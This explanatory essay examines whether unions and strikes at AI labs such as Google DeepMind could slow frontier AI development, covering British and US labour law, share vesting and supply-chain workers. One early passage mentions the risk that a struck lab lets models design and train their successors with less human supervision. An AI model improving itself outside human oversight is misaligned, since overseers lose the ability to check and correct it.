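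This leverage would disappear once models could make the decisions as well. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that this may be close. They define a "superhuman AI researcher" as, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. After reading METR's assessment, all of them expected it to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

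Even then, a strike might hurt the company, which would prefer AI alone to people alone but might do better still with both. The loss from having only AI could stay large for a while if people were still better at a few important decisions. The forecast also relies on METR's estimate, so it has the same wide range and lacks the same evidence. On present evidence, researchers probably have strong leverage for another year or so, and nobody can say with much confidence how long it will last after that.

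A strike could also bring about what the strikers fear, because a lab that suddenly lost its researchers would have a strong reason to let models design and train their successors with less supervision. Amodei calls fully automated self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company, but managers who were falling behind competitors might disagree. Strikers could reduce this risk by demanding in advance that the lab keep people in charge of each new generation of models, and by leaving enough safety staff at work to check whether it did.

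A mandatory wait before labs use new models for research would give workers more time to organise. Amodei has proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, and Anthropic is trying its own 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher by about two months.

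## Can a union bargain over what an AI lab builds?

A union can ask an AI lab to delay a model, but neither British nor American law requires the lab to negotiate about it. Unions have much more legal power over their own members' working conditions. Staff at Google DeepMind in London, who could soon have the first recognised union at a frontier lab, are trying to use that power to gain a say over military work.

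### The union drive at DeepMind

On 5 May 2026, about a week after Google signed its classified deal with the Pentagon, DeepMind's London staff asked management to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. The staff wanted to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using Google's AI, according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). They also wanted an independent ethics body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

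DeepMind employees who already belonged to the CWU voted on whether to ask for recognition, and 98% of those who voted were in favour, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Some reports said that the staff had voted to unionise, while Google told Fortune (2026) that "there has been no vote to unionize". These accounts are compatible because only existing union members voted. The union did not say how many people voted, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff wanted.

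Google turned down the request on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that this opened 20 working days of negotiation, which the two sides could extend. Staff had still not voted by 1 December, when Steinhorn reported that a ballot covering 1,200 people was coming soon.

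Organisers had also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would temporarily stop work on products such as Gemini, according to JBizNews' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionize*. Sofia Liguori, who helped with the union drive before resigning, told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but she did not suggest that one was close.

Steinhorn's sources said management first told staff that unions were undemocratic. Management now argues that a union could negotiate only over hours and holiday pay, not over which contracts or technologies its members work on.

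### What recognition would make Google discuss

Management is mostly right about the legal minimum. A British employer can recognise a union voluntarily and agree to negotiate about anything. If it refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body that can order recognition. The CAC's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records an earlier application by Unite and the CWU over Google UK, but the company still had no recognised union in May 2026.

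The two sides first have to agree on the bargaining unit, the group of workers the union would represent. If they can't, the CAC decides. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reached this stage in October after failing to agree with their employer about managers, according to Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026). A similar dispute at DeepMind could matter a lot, because research team leaders are among the hardest people to replace.

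If most of the unit already belongs to the union, the CAC can usually order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise the workers vote, and a simple majority of those voting is enough. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed an older requirement that at least 40% of the whole unit also vote yes. The change could decide the result at DeepMind, where the organisers hope just over half of the 1,200 staff will vote. With 601 voters, 301 yes votes would win, whereas the old rule required 480.

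An employer that loses must then meet the union and negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but it doesn't have to agree to anything. If the two sides can't agree on how to negotiate, the CAC can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce.

Google is free to add other subjects, such as a right to refuse military work, but the union would have to persuade it to. British managers have resisted similar requests before. In 1976 shop stewards at Lucas Aerospace, an arms manufacturer that was cutting jobs, proposed about 150 civilian products that its workers could make instead, including medical equipment and heat pumps. The company refused to negotiate over the plan.

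Recognition could still help the campaign indirectly. Union representatives would meet managers regularly, and the law would protect them from dismissal for their union work. Many DeepMind employees also need to learn what their colleagues think, since some had not heard of April's letter against the Pentagon deal. A right of access that took effect at the end of October lets unions talk to workers who have not joined one, according to Telecompaper's *Google signs worker access agreement with UK union Prospect*. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that a third union, Prospect, can now recruit at Google's British offices, including King's Cross in London. Google has to let Prospect speak to staff there but does not have to negotiate with the union.

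### When British staff can strike

A British union can call a strike even if the employer does not recognise it. The union must win a ballot of its members and give the employer notice. The strike must also be part of a trade dispute, which is a dispute between workers and their own employer mainly about matters such as terms of employment, dismissals or how the employer divides work among its staff. If the dispute is mainly about something else, the employer can sue the union and ask a court to stop the strike.

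In 1977, a union of broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting football's FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. In *BBC v Hearn*, the Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute and blocked the action. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the union might have had a trade dispute if it had asked the BBC for a contract clause excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused.

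The right of moral refusal that DeepMind's staff want is very close to Lord Denning's clause. If Google rejected it, the union would have a reasonable, though not certain, case that a strike was about its members' terms of employment. In 1982, Lord Cross warned in *Universe Tankships* that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding that the employer write something into contracts. Parliament also narrowed the definition of a trade dispute that year.

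A strike to delay a model would be much harder to defend, because a judge would probably see little connection between staff's fear that the model could harm the public and their own terms of employment. An overtime ban in protest at long hours before a launch would be easier to defend, and might also delay the launch. But if staff messages showed that the hours were only a pretext, Google could argue that the dispute was really about the model.

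### What American law protects

Most frontier lab employees work in the United States, where the main labor law is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled that a Baltimore employer could not fire seven machinists for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop, even though they had no union and had made no formal demand.

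Researchers who walked out together over exhausting hours would have similar protection, but a walkout over danger to the public might not qualify. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, ruled that it did not protect nursing-home employees' call to a state hotline about excessive heat, because the employees were worried about the residents rather than their own conditions. AI researchers could argue that a dangerous model threatens them along with everyone else, but that argument is untested.

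The act's protection also depends on the form of the protest. Employees who stay at work but refuse some of their tasks generally lose it, while those who stop work completely can keep it. Under one version of the proposed pledge across several labs, signers would come to work and do only safety projects, and their employers could probably fire them for it. A full walkout would be safer, though even then a company can permanently replace people who strike for better terms.

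The act excludes supervisors, defined as people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others on the employer's behalf. The courts also exclude managers who set company policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that professors at Yeshiva University were managers, largely because they decided what the university taught and how. A lab could make a similar argument about senior researchers who choose its research directions. The law may therefore give the least protection to the people whose refusal to cooperate would hurt the company most.

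If most of the eligible employees vote for a union, the company has to bargain over wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment. The Supreme Court considered the limits of this duty in *First National Maintenance* (1981). The company, which cleaned nursing homes, had dismissed 35 workers after ending an unprofitable contract with a home in Brooklyn, and their union wanted to negotiate over the decision. The court ruled that the company had to bargain over the effects on the workers, such as severance pay, but not over whether to end the contract.

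The court reasoned that some business decisions, such as "product type and design", affect jobs only indirectly. Whether to train or release a model is a decision of that kind. A union could raise it, but the lab could decline to discuss it, and a union that went on strike to force a discussion would risk violating its own duty to bargain in good faith. If the lab delayed a model and cut jobs as a result, it would have to negotiate over what happened to those employees.

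### A demand about researchers' own jobs

Unions could make a stronger legal case by objecting to the automation of AI research. In 1964 the US Supreme Court ruled that Fibreboard, a manufacturer, should have bargained before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers. A union could argue that a lab does something similar when it gives its researchers' work to AI models. In Britain, a dispute about dismissals or the division of work can be a trade dispute.

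A union demand to limit how much research models do could affect the pace of AI, since labs are speeding up partly by having models do more of it. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood writers won a contract that bars studios from requiring a writer to use AI, which showed that a union can win limits on AI when it affects members' work. The contract limited how studios used AI but did not stop anyone from developing it.

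The argument is weaker while labs are still hiring. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, so its researchers would have trouble showing that models were taking their jobs. By the time they could show it, they might have lost much of their leverage.

| Demand | Must a British employer discuss it after a CAC order? | Could it support a lawful British strike? | Must a US employer bargain over it? |
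|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A personal right to refuse military projects | No | Probably | Probably |
| Limits on replacing researchers with AI | No | Probably, if jobs are at risk | Perhaps |
| Delaying a model that could harm the public | No | Probably not | No |

American unions also have reason to be wary of testing these questions now. The NLRB again has enough members to decide cases, with a Republican majority, and it may reconsider several precedents, including the 2016 decision that let student workers at private universities unionise. A group of student workers at Stanford has withdrawn its union petition amid that threat, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*. Lab employees who brought a case on public safety could likewise get a ruling that left them worse off.

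### Organising without recognition

Labs may agree to meet researchers who are hard to replace even when the law doesn't require it. In November 2026 Scott Alexander argued that these researchers can organise without formal recognition. His argument is persuasive for demands about the pace of development, because recognition would not oblige a lab to discuss them. Informal talks can cover any subject, including a release date. A group such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff also needs no bargaining unit, so it could include managers and people from rival labs.

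Google's American employees already have a union that works this way. The Alphabet Workers Union, founded in 2021, admits anyone at the company without waiting for Google to recognise it. Steinhorn cites government figures showing that only 3.7% of Americans in computer and mathematical jobs are unionised, compared with about 10% of other workers. KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* suggests that AI and anger at the immigration agency ICE are giving more technology workers a reason to join.

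Informal campaigns have won little so far on AI. At Meta, some employees objected to a programme that collects data on them, and began organising through the same branch of the CWU as DeepMind's staff. The company then made a very small change to its own rule, letting employees pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time, according to Tech Policy Press.

Alexander's argument also depends on researchers staying scarce. The introduction to Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) says technology workers have lost power, especially because of AI. This is truer of ordinary programmers than of the few people who lead the training of frontier models. In May the newsletter Obsolete called such people irreplaceable for now, but warned that they were working to make themselves obsolete and would lose their leverage before everyone else. DeepMind's organisers likewise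 told Steinhorn that they want to unionise before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable.

A recognised union is more useful than an informal group for people who expect to need it later. Managers who meet an informal group because they fear resignations can stop when that fear passes, whereas a British employer under a CAC order must keep negotiating. British strikers also have less protection in an informal group, because the law mainly protects those whose union has called a lawful strike after a ballot.

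### Shares and other reasons to hold back

The largest cost of leaving a lab is losing shares that have not yet vested. A company usually grants shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and has $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If the researcher resigned after one year, they would give up $3 million in shares.

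A strike costs far less than resigning if the strikers keep their jobs. Two weeks without pay would cost this researcher about $19,000. If the company also withheld the shares that would have vested in those two weeks, the total would be about $58,000, or roughly a fiftieth of the cost of resigning. A two-week strike would also delay a model much less than a resignation, but a union could ask its members to strike again, which is not possible once they have resigned. A striker whom the company lawfully fired would lose the $3 million too.

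Employees with vested shares face a different problem, because they may lose money if they win a delay. Someone with $5 million in shares loses $250,000 if a delay lowers the price by 5%. DeepMind's staff are less exposed than most, since they hold shares in Alphabet, which also earns money from search, advertising and cloud computing. Anthropic's employees have much more at stake when their company postpones a model.

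Many members of a union might not want a slowdown. OpenAI's staff acted together almost unanimously in 2023, but they did so to bring back Sam Altman. July's *Pacing the Frontier* letter didn't ask for a slowdown, and still only a small minority of each lab's staff signed it. A union whose leaders demanded a slowdown could lose the vote or lose members.

Demands for job security may also attract more support than demands about the uses or pace of AI. Two weeks before that letter, union leaders took a petition for protection against layoffs to Google's headquarters. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026), 4,500 employees had signed it, more than four times as many as signed April's letter against classified military work. The request was also much less controversial, since hardly any employee benefits from being easier to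 lay off.

A contributor to an online discussion, *Unions for AI safety?*, raised two further problems. If the most cautious people move to a company they consider safer, fewer remain to build unions elsewhere. And if managers associate concern about safety with slowing the company down, they may stop hiring people who express it. American and British law both forbid employers from rejecting applicants for union membership, but an employer can easily say that it preferred someone more enthusiastic about the work.

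People who resign also lose their say inside the company. A union could help employees refuse some work without leaving, so that they are still there when managers discuss the next model. DeepMind's organisers have concentrated on military contracts, but one of them told Steinhorn that American researchers' greater fear of extinction might be enough to start a union movement in the US. The organiser also said some Anthropic employees had become interested in organising, especially over how the company concentrates power.

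### Guards, data labellers and builders

AI labs also rely on many workers who don't build models. On 2 September 2026, about 14,000 security officers authorised a strike in California, where they guard the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other technology companies. According to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026), they work for contractors such as Allied Universal and wanted better wages, healthcare and training, none of which concerned AI.

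The week before the guards voted, Allied Universal warned of a strike, and Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days. The guards' union said it had not threatened a strike on those days. A strike by guards could therefore empty a lab's offices, but it would probably not delay a model by much, because researchers can do most of their work elsewhere.

Data labellers are closer to the technology because they write and rate the examples that labs use to train and test models. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the campaign group TechEquity, describes low pay, unpaid training and a lack of benefits. It also discusses the risks of AI, including that these workers may be training systems to automate jobs. In 2023 more than 150 data workers and content moderators in Nairobi voted to form a union,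 mainly because of low pay and the mental harm caused by disturbing material. Their complaints were about how companies treated them, and they did not ask anyone to develop AI more slowly.

Chip workers could do more damage, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips. In July 2024 members of the largest union at Samsung, which makes memory chips for AI, began the first strike in the company's history. They wanted higher pay and more time off. The union tried to disrupt production, but Samsung said its output was unaffected, and the strikers returned to work the next month without a deal. A longer strike at a major chip plant might delay AI development, but it would also affect phones, cars and other products that use the same chips.

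The law makes it difficult for any of these workers to strike over a lab's plans. The guards' dispute is with Allied Universal, and a data-centre electrician's would be with a building contractor. American law generally forbids a union from striking to make its members' employer stop doing business with another company. British law requires a strike to be over a dispute with the workers' own employer. Workers in the supply chain can strike for better pay, but a strike to make OpenAI delay a model would usually be illegal.

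Construction unions mostly want more data centres. Building one employs many electricians, pipefitters and labourers, and their unions often support projects at public hearings in return for a promise to hire union members. Residents who oppose a data centre can therefore find a union arguing against them. In the online discussion about AI safety unions, one contributor did not know of any union that had made faster development its priority. Construction unions come close, but they want the jobs, and faster AI development is a side effect.

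Construction workers have occasionally refused work for the public's benefit. In the early 1970s the Builders Labourers Federation in New South Wales, Australia, imposed more than 40 "green bans" on projects that threatened parks, housing or historic buildings. Residents usually asked for the bans, and several places in Sydney survive because of them. The union's national leaders took over the New South Wales branch in 1974 and ended most of the bans. The bans had been easier for members to support because they had plenty of other work. Refusing to build data centres would be a bigger sacrifice for workers who now depend on those projects.

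The wider American labour movement has asked for rules on how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, joined other groups in a statement published by the think tank EPI. They mainly asked Congress for guardrails to protect workers, and they warned against a federal law too rigid to adapt to rapid changes in AI.
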